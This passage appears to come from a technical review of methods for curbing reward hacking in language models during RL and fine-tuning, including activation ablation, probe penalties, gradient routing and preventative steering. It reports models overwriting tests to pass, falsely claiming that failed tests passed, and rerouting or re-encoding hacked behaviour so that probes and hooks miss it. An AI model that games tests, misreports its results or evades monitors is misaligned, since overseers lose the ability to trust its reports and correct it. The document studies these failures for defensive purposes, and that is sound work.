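Because z is relative to the group, the penalty on each hack also shrinks as hacking spreads. Suppose that all hacks have one score and all other rollouts have a lower one. If hacks make up a fraction f of the group, each has

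z = √((1 − f)/f)

With the additive penalty at α = 2, a hack gets a lower reward than a program that merely compiles only if z exceeds 1.5, which happens when a group of sixteen contains at most four hacks. The multiplicative penalty has a similar limit of three hacks at α = 1, but no limit at α = 2, because 1 − 2S(z) is negative for every positive z.

This matches Wu and Tang's results on Phi-4-mini. With the multiplicative penalty, raising α from 1 to 2 lowered the hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, after which it levelled off. They attribute the multiplicative version's advantage to its concentration on high-reward rollouts, but the change of sign may matter just as much.

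### Hacking rates and coding accuracy

After training, Wu and Tang measured hacking on held-out LeetCode problems where the model could still overwrite the test function. They measured accuracy separately, with overwriting disabled, so a hack couldn't count as a correct solution.

| Training arm | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
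| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Ablation while sampling | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Hacking took the place of real programming skill. Phi-4-mini scored 15.2% when Wu and Tang trained it in an environment where it couldn't overwrite the tests, and 1.2% when it could. The hook closed about a third of that gap, the judge penalty half, and the multiplicative penalty three quarters. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Phi-4-mini scored 57.3% without an intervention, 60.9% with the hook and 65.2% with the multiplicative penalty.

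The hook prevented hacking slightly less well than the additive penalty in both models, but Phi-4-mini ended up more accurate with the hook. These small differences are hard to interpret because the tables give only one figure per arm and no spread between training runs. Wong and colleagues repeated every condition ten times in a similar environment and found that the random seed could affect whether a run ended in hacking.

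Wu and Tang also tested every intervention in the environment that couldn't be hacked, where an ideal safeguard wouldn't reduce accuracy. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 15.2% to 12.6% with the hook. It fell to 12.7% with the additive penalty, which involves no hook and no off-policy mismatch, so a drop of this size can occur without the mismatch. Accuracy was 15.0% with either the judge or the multiplicative penalty.

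Wu and Tang regard these differences as within the sampling variance of the test set, and the other results support some caution. With the hook, Phi-4-mini solved about five fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems, a drop of three points, and its score on a third benchmark, MBPP, didn't change. Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points on LeetCode and gained 2.5 on HumanEval.

A further check on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tested Advantage Modification but not the hook, so the evidence about ablation during sampling comes only from the two older models. The multiplicative penalty cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

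### Details to check before relying on the comparison

Wu and Tang write that Advantage Modification computes the score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. All sixteen rollouts in a group share the same prompt, so they would all have the same score, z would be zero, and neither penalty would have any effect. Numerical noise could produce tiny differences in the scores, but they would be unrelated to hacking.

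Yet the method changed hacking rates by 31 to 75 percentage points, so the description is probably wrong, and the code probably reads the activations at the end of the response or averages them over the response. This is worth checking when reproducing the method, because a score computed from the prompt can't distinguish a hack from an honest solution.

At α = 2, the multiplicative formula would also penalize rollouts in groups without any hacks. Roughly half the rollouts in such a group still score above the group mean, and each would lose at least its whole reward, even if its program was correct. The model could still learn, since correct programs would still earn more on average, but learning should be much noisier. The reported accuracy of 15.0%, against 15.2% without the penalty, is better than one would expect from the formula.

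The judge penalty changes the reward, and therefore the weight update, just as Advantage Modification does. Wu and Tang nevertheless group it with the hook as methods that intervene "only at inference time", and say that this makes both less effective than Advantage Modification. But the judge penalty beat the additive version of Advantage Modification by a wide margin in both models, so whether a method acts through the training signal doesn't predict how well it did.

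### Why hacking survived the hook

According to Wu and Tang, ablating the shortcut direction stopped working because of rerouting, meaning that the model learned during training to produce the hack without depending on that direction.

They didn't measure this in the runs with the hook. The cosine similarities of at least 0.99 between the shortcut direction before and after RL come from other runs. Repeating the measurement after training with the hook wouldn't settle the matter, because it would only show how the model represents the 60 pairs of sentences. The decision to overwrite a test could have come to depend on another part of the activations while that representation stayed the same.

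Hacking can also persist without any rerouting. Wu and Tang's loss has no importance weight, so the hook may only have shrunk a gradient that still pointed towards hacking, as in the toy example. In that case, hacking might still have been rising towards the same level, only more slowly, when the 72.3% was measured.

How effective an intervention appears depends heavily on the length of training. Without an intervention, Phi-4-mini was already hacking successfully by step 100, and the runs stopped at step 200. A hook that delayed the rebound by 80 steps would appear partially protective at step 200 but perhaps not at all at step 400. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps in their coding environment so that hacking would have time to stabilize if it appeared.

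Removing the hook might also explain the 72.3% hacking rate. Wu and Tang describe the hook as part of rollout generation, and their evaluation procedure varies only whether overwriting is permitted, so the hook was most likely off when they measured that rate. If so, the hook might still have been working at the end of training, and the hacking rate might have jumped when they removed it.

The jump could be large. The hook in the toy example lowers the log-odds of a hack by 2.94, which would cut a 72.3% hacking rate to 12%. Wu and Tang's tables don't include the hacking rate in hooked rollouts at the end of training, which is the most useful missing number.

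The slowed gradient and the removal of the hook can both contribute, as they do in the toy example. A more specific prediction of rerouting is that the hook itself becomes less effective as training goes on.

### Hooks that stay on after training

Several papers from late 2026 test the model with the activation edit still applied, so they show how much reward hacking the edit can suppress while it is active.

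Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on programming problems with corrupted tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. One of their edits caps the activation along a hacking direction v at a threshold τ:

h → h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v

With τ = 0, this is the same as Wu and Tang's one-sided ablation. The unedited model hacked 27% of the time. Capping reduced this to 3% or less and did not significantly change the share of intact problems the model solved, which was 75% before the edit. A vector optimised to make honest continuations more likely, and added to every reasoning token, reduced hacking to 0% and raised the solve rate to 82%. Written instructions against reward hacking cut the hacking rate to 2%, although Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less effective in long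 sessions.

A hook can also reduce hacking in a model that learned to hack through RL. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a small monitor on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B before RL, using text written by another model. They applied it to a version that had learned to exploit the test software during RL. Whenever the monitor's hacking score exceeded 0.5, their hook shifted the activations to lower the score. Hacking fell from 37.5% to zero on 64 problems. All twelve answers that had passed the tests honestly still passed, and two more passed honestly, but more responses ended without an answer.

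The monitor was built before the RL training and still worked afterwards, so RL doesn't necessarily make an older hook ineffective against hacking. However, no hook was active during that training, so there was no pressure on the model to hack through activations that the hook doesn't affect. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the same monitor to reduce the reward instead, and hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs.

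The strength of the edit may also explain some of Wu and Tang's result. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a direction for "task badness", the state of a task going badly, from stories about everyday tasks that contained no hacking. They subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B on a programming task with impossible tests, scaling the push as a fraction of the activation's length:

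| Push, as a fraction of the activation's length | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

Just before a hack, the natural component along this direction was about 6% of the activation's length. Removing all of it would change the activation half as much as the weakest push in the table, which still left hacking at 83%. Wu and Tang used a different direction and smaller models, and they edited several layers, so the figures don't carry over directly. But ablation can remove only the component that is already present, so their hook may have been too weak from the start. In that case, much of the hacking would have remained in the rollouts even without any effect from training.

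A stronger intervention causes its own problem. At a strength of 0.25, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible and kept trying honest fixes for longer. At 0.5, it could hardly recognise failure at all. In 13 of 20 episodes it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even directly after a message that they had failed. If a developer used such a hook during rollouts, the update would train the clean policy on text in which the model misreads its own results, and the developer would not see this problem from a hacking rate of zero in the rollouts.

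*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) lets the model hack during training but steers what it learns about hacking into an adapter, a separate set of added weights, which the developer deletes before deployment. Before the deletion, the model used one kind of hack in up to 38% of its attempts, and afterwards it hardly hacked at all. In Wu and Tang's arm, by contrast, the safeguard is what gets removed after training.

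### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The easiest experiment would be for Wu and Tang to switch the hook back on and retest the finished models, which requires no new training. If Phi-4-mini still hacked about 72% of the time, the hook would have either stopped working or never worked well. If hacking dropped sharply, the hook's removal would explain much of the measured rate. They could also apply the same hook to the model trained without an intervention to see how well the hook suppresses hacking that developed in its absence.

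Other runs would test the remaining possibilities:

| Run | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Count hacks with and without the hook at regular intervals | A shrinking gap in log-odds would mean that the hook is losing its effect. |
| Train for 400 steps or more | A rise towards 99.9% would mean that the hook mainly delayed hacking. |
| Use exact importance weights | A return to about 99.9% would mean that the suppression came from the uncorrected mismatch. |
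| Sample without the hook, but randomly discard hacks until they are as rare as in hooked rollouts | The same final rate as with the hook would mean that the rarity of hacks explains the result. |
| Ablate a random direction during sampling | A similar reduction would mean that the shortcut direction isn't essential. |

The random-direction run matters because about half the benefit of exploration steering came from directions with no useful content. Each run would need several seeds, since a ten-point difference between single runs may be due to chance.

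Even if the gap shrank, we would not know where the hack had moved. Wong and colleagues measure representation drift, which could help. They feed the same text to the original and trained models and compare a probe's scores on the two sets of activations. If known hacks score lower in the trained model, its internal representation of them has changed.

In their own runs, penalizing the rollouts that a probe flagged led to such drift. Discarding the flagged rollouts didn't, but some models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. A sampling hook is more like discarding than penalizing, because it makes some hacks rarer without lowering the reward of those that remain. Phi-4-mini could therefore have switched to hacks that never depended much on the shortcut direction, without changing how it represents shortcuts.

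## How models compensate for a blocked direction

A model may keep a behaviour after an ablation partly because of self-repair and partly because of learned compensation. In self-repair, other components offset some of the damage in the same forward pass, without any training. Compensation develops through weight updates. When a hook stays on during rollouts, self-repair can weaken its effect from the first rollout, and compensation could weaken it further as training continues.

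### Self-repair needs no training

Interpretability researchers discovered self-repair by deleting a component and looking for others whose output changed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it does have one, which is that some components always oppose the deleted one and the deletion merely releases that opposition.

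They asked four instruction-tuned models from different families whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they turned its signal down by degrees. At a dose of λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false statements, and at −1 it takes the value it would have had for the opposite statement. Within that range, the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict followed a straight line:

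E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the core, and γ is a fixed coupling between the two. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if own is 0.5, γ is −1.5 and the core's signal is 1, the counterweight contributes −1 in the untouched model, which reduces support for the correct answer. Removing the core's signal changes its contribution to +0.5. This 1.5 increase in support looks like a backup switching on, but the component follows the same rule in both cases.

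Of 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The share of counterweights is high partly because Ahmad and colleagues chose only directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, whereas a backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend. In a well-studied circuit of the small model GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

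These experiments involved neither RL nor reward hacking, but they suggest that in a training run, self-repair is part of the hooked policy from step 0. In the toy example, the hook's push of −2.94 on the log-odds of a hack already includes the effect of self-repair. Self-repair can therefore make a hook weaker than its direct effect, but it gives no reason to expect the hook to keep getting weaker unless training changes the couplings.

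### A two-layer model rebuilds the feature at the first step

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, derives how learned compensation begins in a network small enough to solve by hand. Training is supervised, and the projection stays on throughout, including during the update.

The input x contains some core features and one unwanted feature, u. In the simplest case all of them have variance one and u is independent of the rest. A matrix W turns the input into activations, and a readout vector w turns the activations into a prediction. The model has already learned to use u, with coefficient β. A researcher then finds the direction a along which the activations carry u, scales it to length one, and projects it out with P = I − aaᵀ. This is directional ablation written as a matrix.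 The prediction becomes

ŷ = w · PWx

Let δ be the error, ŷ minus the target. For a loss of half the squared error, one gradient step of size η changes the weights by

ΔW = −η (Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

Δw = −η PW E[δx]

The matrix P left-multiplies the updates to both W and w, which removes their components along a. Neither can change in that direction, so the old encoding of u receives no gradient and stays fixed.

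A new encoding appears elsewhere. Write W_u for the column of W that reads u. Its update is −η (Pw) E[δu]. Immediately after the ablation the prediction lacks its βu term, so the error contains −βu and E[δu] equals −β. The column therefore moves by ηβPw. The surviving readout Pw converts this into a change in the coefficient on u of

ηβ (Pw · Pw) = η‖Pw‖²β

The right-hand side does not depend on how much of u the model has already rebuilt, so the new encoding grows at full speed from the start, without needing a small initial encoding to build on. ‖Pw‖ also cannot be close to zero in a useful model, because the model reads its core features through Pw.

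For example, a model with one core feature c, another feature u, and two activations predicts c + 2u when W is the identity and w = (1, 2). Projecting out the second activation reduces the prediction to c, with Pw = (1, 0) and β = 2. One step with η = 0.1 then moves W_u, the encoding of u, from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). This restores the coefficient on u to 0.2, a tenth of what the ablation removed, and the new part of the encoding lies along the same axis as c.

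The frozen encoding contributes to the output again once the projection is removed. Removing the projection after that single step gives a coefficient of 0.2 + 2 = 2.2, already above the original 2. If the model trained to convergence with the projection on, the rebuilt path would supply the full 2 and the frozen path would still contribute its original 2 after removal, for a total of 4. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would reduce the frozen part. Without it, a developer who ablated a feature throughout training and then removed the hook would have a model that relied on the feature twice as much as before.

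### When stopping early helps

A short run may end before the model finishes rebuilding u. How much this helps depends on whether the core features can substitute for u. Let ρ be the correlation between u and some combination of core features. After the ablation, the model reduces its error by rebuilding u and by relying more on that combination. When ρ is high, the two changes together quickly recover most of the lost accuracy, and weight then shifts slowly from the combination back to u.

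Fel and colleagues solved a simplified case in which every coefficient learns at the same rate m. The share of β that the model has rebuilt by time t is

1 − ½ (e^(−m(1+ρ)t) + e^(−m(1−ρ)t))

and reliance on the substitute peaks at t = ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) / (2mρ). Stopping at that point gives:

| Correlation ρ | Share of β rebuilt | Share of the ablation's added loss still present | Share of β rebuilt at the same loss if ρ were 0 |
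|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 11% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 58% | 6.4% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 2.1% | 86% |

Even with a nearly perfect substitute, the model has rebuilt more than half of its reliance on u by the time it has recovered most of its accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5, stopping early has almost no benefit. A shortcut that increases reward mainly on problems the model can't solve has no good substitute, so early stopping probably does little to prevent that kind of reward hacking.

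### More routes in a residual network

The two-layer model can rebuild the feature in only one place. In a residual network, every block before the projection gets a gradient that pushes it to write u along the surviving readout direction, because the residual stream is a sum and passes the gradient directly to each block. Fel and colleagues proved that only the output matrix of the last block before the projection keeps its frozen part, so earlier blocks can change what they write along the ablated direction.

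Later layers can also write the removed direction u back into the residual stream, and attention can copy it from a different token position. Even with hooks at every later layer, the model could still compensate through any other direction.

### Repeated ablation can produce a nonlinear code

When a feature has moved, a natural response is to find its new direction and ablate that too. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network with one nonlinear block before the projection and one after it. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label from six core features and u. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with u and 60.8% without it.

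With a fixed projection, the network rebuilt u in linear form. Within 100 steps, a refitted linear probe could read u almost perfectly from the projected activations, and the network's accuracy had returned to its maximum. Ablating the new direction during the first 1,000 steps dropped accuracy to between 42% and 56%, lower than the network could reach with the core features alone. The new encoding had formed along the direction the network already used to read the core features, so this second ablation damaged the core features too.

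Refitting the projection every 20 steps worked for only a few hundred steps. By step 800, accuracy immediately after a fresh ablation was within one percentage point of the maximum in all five runs. Just before each refit, a linear probe explained only 12–27% of the variance in u, while a small neural network explained about 95%. The model was still using u as much as ever, but encoded it in a form that linear methods could not fully read or remove.

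A single ReLU unit, which replaces negative inputs with zero, already contains the main ingredient of this code. Give it the sum of a core feature c and u, and one part of its output is proportional to

m(c, u) = ½ (|c + u| − |c − u|)

When c = 3, m equals 1 for u = 1 and −1 for u = −1. When c = −3, the signs flip. If c is positive as often as negative, m is uncorrelated with u, and there is no single direction to ablate. A later nonlinear block that also reads c can undo the flip and recover u. When Fel and colleagues removed that later block and left only a linear readout, repeated ablation reduced accuracy to chance.

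It is unclear how often a researcher can refit before the encoding becomes nonlinear. In a separate sweep with one run per setting, the encoding stayed linear when refits were 20 or more steps apart and became nonlinear only when they were 10 or fewer steps apart.

The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, an image model, as it was trained to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background always matched the bird. Fel and colleagues used LEACE to erase linear information about the background at a middle layer. A refitted linear probe for the background then had an AUC of 59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

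### With the hook on only while sampling

All of these results hold only if the projection is on during the update. If the hook runs only during rollouts, the trainer updates the clean model, where the direction is intact. In the two-layer example, the clean model still predicts c + 2u, so its error has no correlation with u and the rebuilding term is zero. The update can also change the old encoding, so reinforcing a hack can strengthen it.

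The remaining mechanism is selection. The hook changes which rollouts are sampled, and the update reinforces those that earn reward despite the hook. This is an inference from the form of the gradient, and nobody has yet isolated the effect in a trained language model.

Extend the toy example to two different hacks, each worth a reward of 1, with an honest attempt still worth 0.2. Hack A depends on the blocked direction, and the hook divides its odds against an honest attempt by 19. Hack B doesn't depend on that direction at all. Each outcome has its own logit. With a mean baseline, no importance weights and no division by the standard deviation, the expected update to each logit is the outcome's probability in the samples times the difference between its reward and the mean reward:

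| Outcome | Clean probability | Hooked probability | Update without the hook | Update with the hook on while sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 40% | 3.4% | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| Hack B | 10% | 16.1% | 0.04 | 0.104 |
| Honest attempt | 50% | 80.5% | −0.20 | −0.126 |

The hook cuts the push towards hack A to about a seventh of what it would be without the hook. It also makes the push towards hack B 2.6 times as strong, because B appears more often and its reward is compared with a lower mean.

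As B replaces A, the hook will seem to become less effective. At the start, it lowers the log-odds of hacking of either kind by 1.42. If the clean policy later produced A in 10% of rollouts and B in 40%, the same hook would lower them by only 0.21. The model would have switched hacks without building a new internal path to A.

Selection of this kind acts on text, so identical responses to the same prompt lead to the same update, whatever happened inside the sampler. It could still favour particular internal paths indirectly. Under the hook, a hack will be most common on prompts where some other internal feature already supports it, and updates on those prompts would strengthen that feature along with the blocked direction. Rerouting is therefore possible with a rollout-only hook, though the mechanism is less direct than in the two-layer model.

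### Evidence from fine-tuned language models

The direct evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning experiments that applied the edit or penalty during the update, so none of it tests a rollout-only hook in RL. Most of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions.

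In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried penalizing activations along a trait's direction during training. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the penalty failed because training moved the trait to other directions. Nadaf gives no figures for the failure, so the account is better evidence that a trait can move than of how much it moved.

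Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, measured a similar failure over time. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on incorrect financial advice. To choose what to penalise, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into tens of thousands of features. They picked 20 features at layer 20 whose steering could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, they added to the loss

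λ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current value, z₀ its value in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ now the strength of the penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the difference has the opposite sign.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to held-out questions were misaligned after one pass through the data. That fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although the strongest penalty also made 12% of answers incoherent. But in runs with λ = 3,000, misalignment was back to about 32% after a second pass. The penalty term stayed near zero, so the 20 features were still suppressed and the model was misbehaving without them.

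Ustaomeroglu and Qu then investigated how misalignment returned despite the blocked direction. It still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so its return didn't require changes in those layers. When they replaced the layer-20 activation at each generated token with the original model's, misalignment dropped to zero, so the cause was at or before that layer. But replacing the whole activation can't show which direction within it was responsible.

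They also repeated the feature search on the misaligned model and found 20 new candidates. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it could induce in the original model to the misalignment it could remove from the trained one. The new features averaged 14 percentage points, against 24 for the original set. Penalising old and new features together kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. But this combined set contained 100 features instead of 20, and in their other experiments larger sets suppressed more misalignment wherever the features came from, so a fair comparison would be with 100 features chosen without using the misaligned model.

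Nadaf blocked a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and misalignment didn't return in that experiment. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a careful speaker, and extracted up to four directions from the differences at each of three layers. Hooks then projected these directions out in both the forward and backward passes throughout supervised fine-tuning on bad advice. Nadaf removed the hooks for evaluation.

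Without the intervention, 27.7% of answers were broadly misaligned. Projecting out the persona subspace reduced this to 0.0% across 2,100 answers from three training seeds, while projecting out a random subspace with the same number of directions left it at 27.5%. A second pass through the data didn't bring misalignment back. The two subspaces weren't matched for how much of the activation they carried, so the amount removed, rather than which directions were removed, might account for part of the effect.

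This may not contradict the rebuilding result, because the model also failed to learn its narrow task. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removed misalignment specifically or the capacity to play any bad character. The model may instead have learned to give bad advice with the hooks on, through weights that stopped having that effect once the natural component returned. Sampling from the finished model with the hooks on would test this.

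The timing of the projection made a large difference. When Nadaf applied it only at generation, to a model that had already become misaligned, it removed just 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have passed through other pathways in the model, or self-repair may have offset part of the projection's effect.

Models seem to compensate more easily for the subtraction of a constant vector than for a projection. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, whereas a random vector of the same length lowered it. They explain that the subtraction makes the activation's component along the persona direction negative, which gives the optimiser something to compensate for. If the weights learn to add the missing amount back, the addition remains after the steering stops. A projection deletes whatever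 the weights write along the direction, so it leaves no fixed amount to add back. Drake and Eberstadt trained only one seed per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### How to test for compensation

A developer who tracks the gap in the log-odds of hacking between the clean and hooked policies should first measure it before training. That baseline already includes self-repair, so any later change in the gap comes from training. If the gap shrinks, the model may be compensating for the blocked direction or shifting towards hacks that never depended on it.

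The developer can separate those two causes by saving some hacks from before or early in training and computing their log-probabilities at each checkpoint, with the hook on and off. This keeps the mix of hacks fixed. If the hook once lowered a particular hack's log-probability by 3 and now lowers it by 1, the weights have changed so that the model depends less on the blocked direction to produce that text.

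Refitted probes show where the information has gone. The developer should train them on activations after the hook has acted, because the clean activations still contain the old direction. The original probe is little use here, since the ablation removes the component it reads whether or not the model has compensated. The useful comparison is between refitted probes before and after training:

| Change on hooked activations during training | Likely explanation |
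|---|---|
| A refitted linear probe improves | The model has encoded the concept along another direction. |
| Only a nonlinear probe improves | The model has strengthened a nonlinear code. |
| Probes improve only at later layers | Later blocks have rebuilt the concept or decoded it from a nonlinear form. |
| No probe improves, but hacking rises | The hack doesn't need the concept, or the probes have missed it. |

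A probe can only show that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the developer has to ablate the newly found direction together with the old one and count hacks again. If hacking drops, the new direction was contributing to it. If hacking stays high and a nonlinear probe still detects the concept, the model more likely encodes the concept nonlinearly. The developer should also count honest solutions, because a rebuilt concept can share its direction with useful features. Ablating the same number of random directions that account for a similar share of the activation would show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the model.

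The choice of new direction also matters. In the small residual network, the direction that best predicted u had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to 0.52 with the direction along which u moved the activations. When Fel and colleagues projected out the best-predicting direction, u remained fully readable and accuracy didn't change. A developer who ablated a probe's weight vector could wrongly conclude that the model had learned a nonlinear code. A newly computed mean difference between activations with and without the concept is a better choice.

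Nadaf adds a test for behaviour that has disappeared from ordinary samples but is easy to bring back. The developer adds the direction to the finished model's activations and finds the smallest dose that restores the behaviour. That dose should go up if training or editing has removed the behaviour. After Nadaf projected the persona directions out of a model's weights, the smallest dose was still 0.15, the same as in the unedited model. About 97% of the direction extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

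## Keeping the edit on during the update

A developer can remove the off-policy mismatch by leaving the hook on during the update too, so that the same hooked policy generates the data and is trained on them. Apart from engine noise, the importance weights then start at 1 and don't need capping. The choice of constant baseline also no longer affects the expected update, which is 0.038 in the toy example. With the hook on only during sampling, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.20 depending on the baseline.

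If the edit stays on during the update, the mismatch moves from training to deployment. A developer who releases the model without the hook gives users a policy that generated none of the training rollouts. As in the earlier toy example, the model can hack in half of its rollouts with the hook on and in 95% with it off. The developer can avoid this by leaving the hook on permanently, as in the edits that Meek and colleagues tested, but then every copy of the model has to run the hook.

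### What remains after the hook comes off

With a mean baseline and no importance weights, a steering vector that shifts the hack's logit by a fixed amount produces the same expected update whether or not it stays on during the update. The clean policy therefore ends up the same in both cases.

Ablation is different, because it also determines which weights can change. As before, write the hack's logit as s + t, where s comes from the blocked direction and t from everything else. Let s start at 2.94 and t at −2.94, so that the clean policy hacks half the time and the hooked policy 5% of the time. With the hook off during the update, each reinforced hack raises s and t equally. With the hook on, s gets no gradient and only t rises. The hooked hacking rate follows the same path either way, but when it reaches 50% the clean policies differ:

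| Hook on during | s | t | Hacking with the hook | Hacking without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 5.88 | 0 | 50% | 99.7% |
| Sampling and update | 2.94 | 0 | 50% | 95% |

Keeping the ablation on prevents the extra growth in s, but the original s still comes back when the hook comes off.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model by RL with the same steering or ablation hook on during both sampling and the update, so there is no direct comparison with a sampling-only hook. Adding just one training arm to Wu and Tang's setup would provide that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the text is fixed in advance and the hook is on only during the update.

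### Why fine-tuning adds the unwanted trait

Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors*. To stop a model from learning a bad trait from its training data, the developer adds the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

A small calculation shows why the sign flips. Suppose 90% of the training answers show the trait. Supervised training matches the model's probabilities to the data, so at convergence the trait's log-odds with the hook on are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If the hook supplies a fixed amount a, the weights supply 2.20 − a, and only that part remains when the hook comes off:

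| Hook during fine-tuning | Log-odds without the hook | Trait rate without the hook |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 90% |
| Adds 3 | −0.80 | 31% |
| Subtracts 3 | 5.20 | 99.4% |

The last row is the effect that Drake and Eberstadt ran into when they steered away from a persona during fine-tuning and misalignment rose.

In RL, a sampling hook changes which text the model learns from, so a developer who wants fewer hacks in the data uses the hook to suppress them. In supervised fine-tuning, the text is already fixed, so the hook changes only how much of the fit to that text has to come from the weights.

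Adding the unwanted direction might still slow hacking in RL, though for another reason. GRPO has no target frequency to match, so it doesn't train the weights to cancel the vector. But if a hook adds 2.94 to the hack's logit, 95% of rollouts are hacks from the start, and reward differences within groups soon disappear. In the toy example, the clean policy then takes 14 times as long as in ordinary training to reach a 95% hacking rate, or 3.6 times as long with large groups and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. However, honest solutions become rare in the rollouts, so the model has little chance to learn the task.

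### How well preventative steering works

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written to be "evil", such as advice on manipulating people. They added the evil vector at layer 20 for every token during fine-tuning and removed it for testing. GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil. The score was 91.7 when the model was trained without steering, 63.3 at a steering strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. A random vector of the same length as the one used at strength 2 barely lowered the score.

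They also measured the gradient at the steered layer to see which way training was pushing the activations. Without steering, training pushed them towards evil, with a cosine similarity of 0.012 to the evil vector. With steering at strength 2, it pushed them away, with a cosine of −0.021. After training, with the vector removed, the model's activations lay further from evil than the original model's, as the calculation above predicts if the weights learn an offset.

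By the same reasoning, preventative steering should reduce a trait the model already has, and Grant and colleagues found that it did. When they continued training an already evil model on evil data, its evil score ended up 61 points lower with steering than without it.

A common explanation is that the vector "explains away" the trait, making the data less surprising and leaving less for the weights to learn. That fits weak steering, which lowered the loss on the evil text. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, however, and at 2 it was higher than without steering, even though the protection was much better. For a vector v added at every position with strength ε, the chain rule gives

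dL/dε = Σ ∇L · v

where L is the loss, the gradient is taken with respect to the activation, and the sum runs over positions. Past the minimum, a stronger push raises the loss, so gradient descent moves the activations against v. The vector then supplies more of the trait than the data call for, and the weights learn to counteract it.

This push along the trait direction is only part of the mechanism. When Grant and colleagues removed that component of the gradient in one-epoch runs but left the steering on, the evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90.0 of undefended training.

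Steering that protects a model from learning a bad trait can also keep it from learning something useful in the same data. In one test, every evil answer was also written in capital letters, a harmless habit the model should learn. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals. Steering at strength 2 reduced this to 50.8%, while the evil score fell from 91.9 to 37.5. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the evil and the capitals too. Results also varied by trait and model. For hallucination, the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

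*Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Runjin Chen and Arditi, 2025) tested a more practical case, teaching the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering kept hallucination at its original level, with 79% accuracy. Subtracting the vector after training, strongly enough to get the same hallucination score, cut accuracy to 37%.

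They also steered while training on harmless medical answers, including some the model had written itself. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, so training with the vector shifted the model even when the data contained no bad trait. A developer who uses preventative steering as a precaution therefore changes the model's character, though perhaps for the better in this case.

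### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

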